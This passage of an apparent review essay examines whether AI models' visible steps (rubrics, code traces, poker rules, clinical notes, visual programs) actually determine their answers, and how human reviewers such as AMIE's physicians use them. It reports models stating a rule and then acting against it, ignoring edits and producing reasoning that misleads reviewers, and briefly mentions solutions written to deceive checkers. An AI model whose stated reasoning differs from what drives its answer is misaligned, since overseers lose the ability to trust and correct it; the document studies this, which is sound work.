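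The size of the edit may also matter. A correction replaces the whole structure and can change several entries at once, while an introduced error may change only one. A fairer comparison would make both edits on the same questions, for instance by correcting a checklist and then restoring the original mistake. Until someone does this, the asymmetry is a reason to check that corrections take effect, but it doesn't show that edits fail because they are corrections.

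### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

One code example is a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace gives *y* = 4 and the answer is 8. The researchers change the trace to *y* = 7, so a model that follows it should answer 14. But the function and its input are still in the context, and the function still returns 8. A model that answers 8 fails the test, although most programmers would give the same answer.

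The fall from 0.74 to 0.16 for Qwen3-235B may therefore partly reflect good reasoning about code. It still shows that the trace does not control the answer, which matters to anyone who hopes to steer the model by editing the trace. Whether the model should follow an edit depends on the edit's purpose. A teacher who overrides a rubric entry may know something that is not in the prompt, such as a department's policy on partial credit, and then the model should defer. If the edit is a claim about the evidence, a model that checks it against the input could catch a reviewer's mistake. The standard prompt does not specify which case applies.

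Rejecting a correction is harder to defend, because the corrected structure agrees with the reference. For a developer, knowing how often models accept corrections is probably more useful than a score that mixes corrections with deliberate errors.

The models also had to go straight from the last entry in the structure to the grade or verdict, without writing out any reasoning in between. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode to make the comparison between model families fair. Written reasoning might help a model add up a rubric correctly, but it might also give the model more opportunity to detect that an edit contradicts the input. The results are therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models would behave, and it is hard to predict whether they would follow edits more or less often.

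### Poker players that state a rule and break it

A wrong grade after an edit could mean that the model overrode the rubric or that it added incorrectly, and the two scores don't distinguish these cases. Wang's (2026) preprint, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, comes closer to distinguishing them by having models write down their numbers, rule and decision separately. However, the setting is Texas Hold'em poker, and nobody edits what the models write.

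At each turn the model estimates its equity, roughly its chance of winning, and the pot odds, which are the cost of calling divided by the pot plus that cost. If a call costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.17. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The model writes all of this on labelled lines, followed by a decision, then outputs the action the game carries out.

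This allows two comparisons. The action should match the stated decision, and the stated decision should follow from the model's own numbers and rule. Wang also computes a reference action by simulating 500 deals per turn, and sorts the decisions that differ from it by cause:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that contradicted the stated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong decisions with a poor equity estimate | 37.8% | 51.5% |
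| Wrong decisions that misapplied the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Wrong decisions in borderline cases | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Misapplied rules as a share of all readable decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |

The models' actions almost always matched their stated decisions. When a program instead searched Haiku's free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4%, mostly because the program picked out options that the model had considered and rejected. The stated decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167 and restated the rule, which called for a raise, but decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength".

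Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. Wang takes this as a sign of hedging, since a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions. But if the rule called for a raise in most hands, most departures from it would look cautious whatever their cause. The rule is also crude, and a call with a weak hand against several opponents may be good poker. As with the edited code trace, breaking the stated rule isn't always a mistake in the game, but it does mean the rule didn't produce the decision.

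The true misapplication rates are probably higher than reported, because Wang looked for misapplied rules only among decisions that differed from the reference. Wang therefore did not count decisions that broke the model's own rule but matched the reference.

### Telling or training the model to follow the structure

Haiku misapplied the rule less often when told to apply it mechanically and add no caveats about the hand. The share of decisions in which it did so fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and its agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

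Somov and colleagues tried something similar with two stronger prompts. The first includes a warning that someone may have altered the structure and gives the structure priority over the original input. The second describes the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", to be followed even against common sense. Results varied widely by model. On fact-checking, the second prompt raised consistency before and after the edit from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B. On chemistry grading, Qwen3-235B improved from 0.70 to 0.86, while Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.27 to 0.17. The researchers call the benefits of prompting limited. That fits the two 8-billion-parameter models they discuss most but understates the gains for some larger ones.

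Under the strongest prompt, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on fact-checking fell from 40% to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would be right about half the time, so the model's replies had probably stopped matching the format the scoring program expected. The same measurement problem may explain, at least in part, its low fact-checking scores under the standard prompt.

The researchers also trained the two smaller models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred reply followed the edited structure and the other kept the original decision. For Qwen-3 8B, consistency before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but it got no better at accepting edits, with consistency going from 0.31 to 0.29. Llama-3.1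 8B gained only one to three points on three benchmarks and 12 on code, where results varied widely between training runs.

Both remedies have a drawback that these scores do not measure. A model that learns to follow every edit will also follow a reviewer's mistakes, so it is less useful as an independent check on the reviewer.

### Letting a program compute the decision

A more direct remedy is to have a tool do the last step instead of the model. After filling in the rubric, the model calls the tool with a list such as [true, true, false, true], and the tool applies *C* and returns the grade. If a teacher has changed the third entry, the model only has to pass on the changed list.

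Somov and colleagues tested this with eight models. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were two small models that had trouble writing a correct tool call. On chemistry grading, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B had a gap of 0.18. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers give the original fact-checking gap for Qwen-3 8B as 0.63 in one place and 0.41 in another.

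Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because the decision was hard to compute, rather than because models bypassed the structure. The experiment cannot quite establish this, because a model with the tool passes the test by copying the edited list and cannot override the edit. The gap would close whether the model had been adding badly or ignoring the teacher. On code traces, they themselves favour the explanation that models ignored the teacher, since the larger Qwen models did worst without the tool and recovered most with it.

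When a tool makes the decision, the decision is also only as good as the structure. Averaged over all 12 models, accuracy with the tool fell on three of the four benchmarks, from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on code, and stayed about the same on chemistry grading. Without the tool, a model could write a faulty query and still give the right verdict, but with the tool, the faulty query determines the verdict. The lower accuracy may be acceptable in a pipeline with a reviewer, who can at least find the fault and repair it.

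In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues train small models to write a whole solution as a graph of operations, which a program then executes. To see whether the models also used the graph for their own answers, the researchers asked them to state an answer after writing it. One set of problems redefined the arithmetic operators, so that 20 + 10 might be 28. Executing Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer to 44.29% of these problems, but the model's stated answer was right for only 0.20%. In 42.0% of cases, it stated the answer to the original problem, which used ordinary arithmetic.

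The researchers attribute this to memory, because the original problems are well known and probably appeared in the training data. Memory may not fully explain it, since the same model stated the right answer to 21.22% of the problems before the graph training. Either way, a reader who saw a sound graph followed by a stated answer would have been wrong to assume that the graph produced the answer. Executing the graph ensures that the final answer comes from it, but restricts the method to problems that fit the format. On competition mathematics, the graph-trained models averaged 19% accuracy, against 61% for models trained to reason freely.

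The same division of labour works outside mathematics, both in programs that answer questions about images and in Zabolotnii's system, which fills in a 134-item medical form for patients with shortness of breath. A language model condenses the clinical note into a summary with nine headings, and ordinary code turns the summary into form entries. If the summary lists a heart rate of 105 beats per minute as tachycardic, the code enters "tachycardic". A reviewer can trace every completed entry to a line in the summary and a rule in the code.

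But the trace stops at the summary, and a rubric has the same limit. A model might form a general impression that a student deserves 7 points, perhaps because the answer is long and confident, and then mark whichever items add up to 7. The tool would return 7, and it would return 10 after the teacher's correction, so the model would pass both of Somov and colleagues' tests. The rubric would determine the grade, but it wouldn't show why the model had marked those items. To investigate that, researchers would have to change the student's answer, for instance by making it sound less confident, and see which rubric entries changed.

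Omissions are also easy to miss. Over 85% of the errors in Zabolotnii's system were facts that the model had left out of its summary, and the code enters "unknown" in the form for anything missing. A reviewer has to check the clinical note to tell whether the doctor never recorded the fact or the model overlooked it.

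## Physicians and other reviewers who read the steps

When a teacher corrects a rubric entry, the correction affects the grade only if the model applies it. In medicine, developers can instead let the reviewer make the final decision, by having a physician rewrite the diagnosis before it reaches the patient. Google's guardrailed AMIE, from July 2025, works this way, and its trial recorded in detail what experts do with a model's written steps. The physicians corrected invented details well, but their edits worsened the system's diagnoses more often than they improved them.

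### An interview that withholds the diagnosis

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text chat. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, start from the legal constraint that only licensed professionals may diagnose a patient or prescribe a treatment plan, and that they remain accountable for it. Some earlier systems met this requirement with near-live supervision. A general practitioner has to rate every reply from Mo, a chat assistant, within 15 minutes, so the number of patients Mo can serve depends on how many doctors are free. Guardrailed AMIE separates the interview from the review, so the physician can look at the case whenever it suits them.

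During the interview the system may not give individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation (such as a test, a drug or a change of diet) tailored to this patient. Three agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash share the work:

1. The dialogue agent conducts the interview. It takes a general history first and updates a summary of the patient before each reply. Once it can form a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms, it asks questions that help to tell those conditions apart and revises the list at every turn. At the end it presents its summary, asks the patient to correct it and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
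2. The guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient does. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts per turn.
3. The note agent turns the finished transcript into a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and examination findings), Assessment (the likely diagnoses) and Plan (the next steps). It writes them in that order, so that the diagnoses can build on the facts, and then drafts a message to the patient.

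When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, the system acknowledged the worry and said it could not give a diagnosis.

### What the physician can and cannot see

The physician reviews the case on a screen that Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit any part of the note and the draft, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Models often failed to use corrections to checklists, but that can't happen with edits to the message because the patient receives the physician's wording.

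The physician can check the note against the transcript beside it. If the note records no fever, the physician can look in the transcript for the question and the patient's reply. The Assessment also includes reasons for its ranking of the possible conditions, and the physician can compare these reasons with the facts in the note and with medical knowledge.

None of the components Vedadi and colleagues describe shows how the model formed its view. The running summaries and provisional diagnoses that guided the interview are missing, as are the replies that the guardrail agent rewrote. The note agent writes its reasons in a separate model call, working from the transcript after the conversation ends, so its reasons for putting a condition first may differ from the dialogue agent's reasons for asking about it. The two agents use the same base model and may well reason alike, but a physician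 cannot confirm this from the screen.

### Sixty simulated patients

The trial used 60 invented cases with known answers. Half involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently, and half involved conditions it does not. Patient actors played each case three times: once with guardrailed AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with a clinician from a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. The clinicians also worked by text chat, had to withhold individual advice, and wrote their own notes.

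Twenty more experienced physicians reviewed the cases. They were not told who or what had conducted each interview, though they may have guessed which were AMIE's because its notes were much longer than the others. They were instructed to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 physicians then rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

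| Measure (% of cases unless stated) | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview free of individual advice | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| Correct condition listed first | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Average share of the recommended next steps in the plan (%) | 38.5 | 32.9 | 34.1 |
| Message sent to the patient, edited or not | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |

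A language model scored the second and third rows against the known answers, and the physician raters also preferred AMIE's diagnoses and plans. AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs on a list prepared for each case, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. (A good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them.)

The first row is approximate, because a single rater judged each interview and it is unclear exactly what counts as "individual advice". Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of them. No interview by guardrailed AMIE definitely contained such advice, but one of the physicians told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood work and that the dose needed adjusting, before any reviewer had approved this advice.

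These results do not show that AMIE is a better clinician than the people it was compared with. Doctors learn to form and discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, but here they had to hold back from doing so in a typed conversation, without any training for it. Vedadi and colleagues say the workflow was built around an AI system and warn against using the human scores to judge ordinary practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

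### What the reviewers changed

The reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. In AMIE's notes, they saw one most often in the Plan, at 50%. They often added an important test or moved the patient to a higher level of care, and they removed details that the patient had never mentioned.

The reviewers also shortened AMIE's notes, often by cutting the justification for the differential diagnosis, which is the part that most resembles a chain of thought. They may still have used it in their own decisions and removed it only because the next reader would not need it. The trial had no group of reviewers who received the diagnoses without the justification, so it can't show whether the justification affected anyone's decision.

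Invented or misremembered details appeared at a rate of 12.5% in AMIE's notes, compared with 21% and 14.3% in the notes of the two human groups. One of AMIE's notes missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then listed gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Without that pain the condition is less likely, so the reasoning would have seemed sensible to a physician who read only the Assessment, and the mistake is obvious only when the note is compared with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented details, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the edits and give no rate.

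After the edits, however, raters considered AMIE's differential diagnosis more appropriate in only 4 of 60 cases (6.7%) and less appropriate in 13 (21.7%), with no change in the other 43. By contrast, the edits improved 20.0% of the physicians' diagnoses and 16.7% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Part of the difference is probably that AMIE's lists were right more often to begin with, and a list that already has the right condition at the top can only stay the same or get worse. Vedadi and colleagues mention a related possibility, regression towards the mean. Edits to AMIE's plans improved its recommendations for follow-up but made its choice of investigations worse.

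The independent raters also criticized the decisions, judging the reviewer's decision right in half of AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the message to the patient needed different editing, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. These raters were physicians with about as much experience as the reviewers, so some of this is disagreement between peers. Some reviewers said in interviews that they edited for several audiences at once, including the next doctor and the billing department, while the raters may have had only the patient in mind. That explanation works less well for the diagnoses, because each invented case had a known answer.

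A licensed physician's signature settles who is accountable, which was the legal problem the design was meant to solve. The physician's review did not reliably make the result more accurate, but reviewers had no training in the task, and Vedadi and colleagues expect that practice would help.

### How long the review took

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60% of the time a physician needed for a complete text consultation. The consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, so the often-quoted 40% saving comes from comparing different doctors in different studies.

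Reviews of AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviews of the human clinicians' cases, probably because there was more to read. The reviewers rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of AMIE's cases, but found reading and editing the notes hard work. Vedadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which making a medical decision aid more interpretable increased the mental effort of using it, largely because of long text explanations. If a pipeline shows every step, a busy doctor has less time for each and may skim the one that is wrong.

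### Real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested a different version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with the system up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their clinician.

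Safety therefore depended on live supervision again. A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or severely distressed, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Immediately afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, which is encouraging, but the study tested the system only with a physician watching. The study later appeared in *The Lancet* with 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that supervisors flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases.

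The treating clinician received the transcript and a summary with the possible diagnoses, but not AMIE's management plan. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that clinicians returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 visits and had read the material beforehand in 44 of those. The material helped them prepare in 33 of the 44 (75%), and in 25 they thought it might have changed their approach. The 75% leaves out visits for which clinicians didn't read the material or didn't reply, and 33 is about a third of all 98 visits. One clinician considered AMIE's output somewhat harmful because it included lymphoma among the possibilities, which may have frightened the patient.

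Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and first in 56%. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the full medical record.

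All the clinicians had access to AMIE's summary, so the study has no comparison group to show whether reading it improved their decisions. The accuracy figures are also harder to interpret because some clinicians had read AMIE's list before they made the diagnoses that later served as the correct answers, and the list may have influenced them.

A randomized study could provide the missing comparison. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced one with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, and its *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing. Google DeepMind is developing an "AI co-clinician", in which one agent monitors another as it talks to the patient and doctors keep the final authority. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats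 GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, doctors preferred its answers to those of GPT-5.4 with search on 63 of 98 questions and preferred GPT-5.4's on 30. In 120 simulated visits, however, experienced physicians did better than the system, especially at noticing critical warning signs.

### What a fair test of visible steps would measure

The AMIE studies show what reviewers did with a model's steps, but not whether the steps helped them judge the answers. To find that out, researchers would have to give reviewers the same answers with and without the steps, include some wrong answers, and record how long the reviewers took and how often they accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones.

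Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right. Without the reasoning, reviewers accept 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so they make the correct decision 80 times. With the reasoning, they accept 78 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so they make the correct decision 82 times. Their overall accuracy improves slightly, but in a clinic the six additional wrong answers they accept could outweigh that gain.

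Both effects are realistic. In the prover-verifier experiments, people judged clearer solutions more accurately, but they also seemed to miss more mistakes in solutions written to deceive. The three studies below, of people who work with pipelines, add some evidence about how useful the steps are, but none made the full comparison.

### Editing the data between model calls

The most favourable result is also the oldest. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) describes an interface that lets users see a chain of model calls and edit the data passed between them. In one example, a user wants to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly message with concrete advice. The feedback is that the slides have too many words, the talk wanders and the speaker doesn't engage the audience. A single model call produced an impersonal paragraph that did not offer suggestions for all three problems.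 The chain splits the feedback into separate problems, suggests remedies for each and combines everything into one paragraph. Before the last call, the user can delete a bad suggestion or add a better one.

Twenty people used both this interface and an ordinary one based on the same model. They got better results with the chain about 82% of the time, and found it more transparent and easier to control. When the output was poor, some ran one step by itself to find the fault.

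It is hard to tell how much of this came from seeing the steps. The chain also gave the model smaller and easier tasks, which could have improved the results even if nobody had read the intermediate text. The model was much weaker than current ones, so users had more to repair. The study does support a practical advantage of steps that feed the next call. A user can edit a suggestion, run the rest of the chain and see what happens, rather than only agreeing or disagreeing with a finished explanation.

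### Reasoning that tells a reader little about the answer

Researchers at Intel Labs reached a much more negative conclusion. In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) studied a system designed to guide factory technicians through a task, using toy vehicles in place of machinery. A planning agent decides which other agents to call. One retrieves the assembly instructions, and others write the answer and check that it is safe. The researchers ran the system with three small models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and with versions of them trained to write out their reasoning.

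Three of the researchers scored a sample of the answers and the reasoning, and GPT-4o scored the full set. The scale ran from −1 for a dangerous answer to 1 for a correct one, with 0.5 for partly correct or confusing content. The versions that wrote out their reasoning gave worse answers. Reasoning scores were only weakly related to answer scores, because much of the reasoning was incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong. Accepting answers because their reasoning looked good would therefore not have helped a reviewer much.

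One question was what the dump box of a toy truck is connected to. The model's reasoning began with the instructions for the toy, moved on to what a dump box "typically" is, and ended with a transmission and a clutch, neither of which the toy has. Someone reading the reasoning could see roughly where it drifted from the toy to a real truck, which may help a developer. Manuvinakurike and colleagues argue that the reasoning does not explain why it drifted, and that working out a cause took considerably more effort. They guessed that either the model preferred the more familiar meaning or the instructions had not reached the context properly.

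The paper claims that such explanations do not help end users understand the system or achieve their goals, but no end users took part. The claim rests on the scores and the researchers' reading of examples. GPT-4o's scores also agreed only modestly with the human ones. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.48 on questions about the system and the workplace and 0.28 on questions about the toys. The results are good evidence that small models can write reasoning of little diagnostic value, but only weak evidence about what technicians would do with it.

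### Finding the agent that failed

In a longer pipeline, people may first need help finding the relevant step. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who worked with multi-agent systems. One complained that agents carry on after something has clearly gone wrong, and another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. The researchers' tool, XAgen, turns the record of a run into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model judges each task's output against its goal, and users can add comments or change an agent's instructions.

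Eight people used XAgen and a baseline of raw logs and a commercial dashboard. They had to repair two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing a webpage and one for writing a survey of related research. Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best and gave the lowest rating to the feature for adding their own feedback, perhaps because each session lasted only 20 minutes.

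The study recorded participants' opinions, not how quickly or accurately they found the faults, though Wang and colleagues plan to measure both. The baseline also showed the steps, in a less readable form, so the result is about how the steps were presented. The participants knew that something was wrong, unlike a reviewer who has to notice that a plausible output is faulty.

Some participants copied the judge model's explanations straight into their revised instructions, and one described its feedback as "sometimes even more thorough than my own". This may be sensible if the judge is accurate, but Wang and colleagues have not yet tested its accuracy, and a person who adopts the judge's view no longer provides an independent check.

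### Checking a step against something else

These results may differ largely because of what reviewers had besides the text. The physician who read that gallbladder inflammation was unlikely could go back to the transcript and find the missed symptom. A technician holding the toy truck can see that it has no clutch, however confident the explanation sounds. Without the transcript or the truck, either reader would have to rely on general knowledge and on whether the argument was coherent, as the gallbladder argument was.

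Expertise helps with some steps more than others. A physician can tell from training whether a symptom makes a diagnosis more likely, even if the model is the only source for that claim, but not whether a particular patient reported the symptom.

For agents that use tools, the record of their actions can serve as the transcript. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, recommend linking each intention in an agent's written reasoning to the action that followed, the tool's output and the resulting change in the agent's state, and flagging any mismatch. If an agent writes that it checked a patient's allergies before it suggested a drug, the log shows whether it opened the allergy record, but not whether the record affected the suggestion.

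Lawyers face a similar task when they decide which documents to give the other side in a lawsuit and which are privileged, such as confidential advice to a client. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a screen that shows the document beside the agent's reasoning, uncertainty level and suggested labels. An attorney can then check a claim about who wrote an email by reading the email.

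Sinha and colleagues' simulation with 5,000 synthetic documents tested when to involve an attorney, not whether the reasoning helped the attorney decide. The agent alone wrongly cleared 8.3% of the privileged documents for release. Sending the 23.7% of documents with the most uncertain labels to attorneys reduced this to 3.2%, and having them review everything reduced it to 0.4%. They describe the partial review as saving about 76% of attorneys' hours at a comparable risk, but it wrongly cleared privileged documents at eight times the rate of full review.

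The method for choosing those documents can also miss errors. The agent classifies each document ten times, with a separate rationale each time, and the system measures how much the ten labels disagree. If all ten rationales lead to the same wrong label, the measured uncertainty is zero, and this test will not send the document to an attorney.

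## Visual question answering by small programs

Visual question answering is the task of giving a text answer to a question about an image. A vision-language model can do this in one call, but then nobody can tell whether the answer was based on the right object. In visual programming, a language model turns the question into a short program, and running the program produces the answer along with a picture or value for every step. A reviewer can check these steps against the image. The program computes the answer from the visible steps, so the answer must depend on them, which few of the pipelines so far could guarantee. However, the steps can still be wrong when the answer is right.

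### From a question to a program

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, describe VisProg, a system with 20 modules. Each module is a trained model or an ordinary function that does one job, such as locating an object, cropping an image or counting boxes. For questions about images, GPT-3 receives about 20 handwritten examples, each pairing a question with a program, and a new question, but not the image. It then writes a program for the new question in the same style.

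Take the question "Is the mug to the left of the laptop red?" This program is invented but follows the pattern of their examples:

| Line of the program | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| `BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='laptop')` | The photograph with a box around the laptop |
| `IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)` | The part of the photograph to the left of that box |
| `BOX1=Loc(image=IMAGE0, object='mug')` | The same part with a box around the mug |
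| `IMAGE1=Crop(image=IMAGE0, bbox=BOX1)` | The mug |
| `ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE1, question='What color is the mug?')` | "red" |
| `ANSWER1=Eval("'yes' if {ANSWER0} == 'red' else 'no'")` | "yes" |
| `RESULT=ANSWER1` | "yes" |

An interpreter runs the lines in order and stores each result under its name so later lines can use it. Each module also produces a small visual summary of its input and output, and the interpreter joins these into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. If the first module puts its box around a tablet, the reader can see the mistake. If the colour module answers "maroon", the reader can see that the result is "no" because the program compares the answer with the exact word "red".

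VisProg was only slightly more accurate than the question-answering model it uses. On a sample from GQA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps, that model scored 47.8% when given each question directly. VisProg scored 48.2% with randomly chosen examples in the prompt, 50.0% with hand-picked ones and 50.5% with a vote over five runs.

The rationales were more useful for finding faults. Gupta and Kembhavi read about 100 per task and found that wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples. In two other tasks, image editing and naming people and objects in images, they used the rationales to reword instructions that had failed, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". This raised editing accuracy from 59.8% to 66.4% and the naming score from 63.7% to 75.7%. The gains show that someone who has seen a failure can often repair it,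 but it is unclear how much the rationales helped, because nobody tried rewording the same instructions without them.

ViperGPT (Surís and colleagues, 2023) has the language model write ordinary Python, with loops, sorting and conditions. The supplement to *ViUniT* (2025), a paper on testing visual programs, includes an adapted version of ViperGPT's toolkit. One example in the supplement has the same form as the mug question, but with nonsense words in place of the objects. With the laptop and mug substituted for those words, the code finds all the laptops, takes the first, crops to its left and checks whether the mug there is red. It would crash if the list of laptops were empty, and the final check presupposes that there is a mug.

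### Modules that don't do what their names suggest

VisProg builds programs from modules that already worked on their own. Neural module networks, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, have a similar structure, but their modules are parts of one network. Training usually adjusts these modules together using only the final answer, so a module named "find" gets no direct feedback on whether it finds anything.

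Suppose a picture contains a black dog and a white one, and the program for counting the black dogs is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. If "find" returns only the black dog, "filter" can pass it on unchanged and the count is still 1, so training has nothing to correct. But a reader of the program would expect "find" to return both dogs.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured how common this problem was in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. Annotators marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples from NLVR2 and 215 questions from DROP, the reading-comprehension benchmark. The task in NLVR2 is to judge whether a sentence correctly describes two images. The networks followed correct programs, so any errors came from the modules.

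For images, the score (F1) combines the share of a module's chosen boxes that were right with the share of all the right boxes that it chose. Modules could choose only among boxes that a separate detector had proposed, which limited the overall score to at most 0.89 out of a possible 1. The last two modules in the table deal with relations between objects.

| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | All modules | Find | Filter | With-relation | Relocate |
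|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Counting by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Counting that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| The same, with pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| The same, with pretraining and isolated words | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

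The most accurate network had by far the lowest overall module score. Its counting module received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could learn to perform "find" and "filter" itself. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the final count of three was still correct.

The remedies in the table make it harder for one module to perform another's task. The simplest counting module only adds up the probabilities it receives, so its count can be right only if the earlier modules choose well. Pretraining uses images with labelled boxes to train "find" and "filter" directly on their own tasks. The last remedy hides the rest of the sentence from a module. A language model's representation of a word depends on the words around it, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may also include the information that the car is red. In one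 case, "find" was supposed to look for llamas but apparently looked for llamas that were eating, and found none. It found the llamas once the researchers hid the other words.

All the remedies together raised the overall score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The score was still far below 0.89, so the improved network's steps would often have misled a reader. Part of the shortfall came from rare objects. The average score was 0.71 for finding dogs but 0.05 for finding safety pins.

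On the text questions, the researchers used a penalty that grows as a module puts less weight on the marked words. Training the modules that find numbers and dates on automatically generated labels cut the penalty from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. This supervision also helped the network answer new kinds of question. After training on questions about maximums and "greater than", the network scored 32.3 on questions about minimums and "less than" without the supervision and 78.3 with it. The image networks showed no such benefit, and the one with the least accurate modules tended to generalize best.

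Subramanian and colleagues call a module faithful if its output matches what a person would expect from its name. Even the unfaithful networks produced their answers by running the modules in the order the program gave, but the name "find dogs" misdescribed what one module did.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Using already trained modules removes most of this problem, but the program itself may be wrong. Gupta and Kembhavi's error analysis would not reveal a faulty program that happened to give the right answer. For example, a program that skips the crop and uses any mug in the photograph will answer the mug question correctly whenever the only mug is to the left of the laptop.

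For the 2024 preprint of *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (ViUniT), Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues had people examine 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. The abstract reports that 33% of the programs were incorrect, but the introduction gives 33% as the share that were *correct*, and a later section puts the fully correct share at 77%.

The figure of about a third incorrect is probably right. According to the introduction, 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, would have needed significant rewriting. That fits 33 incorrect programs, since 70% of 33 is about 23, but not 67. The 77% also appears to include programs that the graders thought had "some issues". Most likely, about a third of the programs had some fault and just under a quarter had a serious one. These figures are imprecise because the two graders often disagreed about the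 exact grade, with a kappa of only 0.24 on a four-point scale.

An earlier method in *PropTest* (2024) checks whether a program returns the right kind of answer. For the question "What appliance is above the bananas?", the answer should be one or two words and name an appliance. "Toaster" would pass even if the toaster were below the bananas. ViUniT instead tests the program on other pictures:

1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible images, each with the answer that a correct program should give.
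2. The system picks five descriptions that cover the different answers and vary as much as possible otherwise.
3. An image generator draws them.
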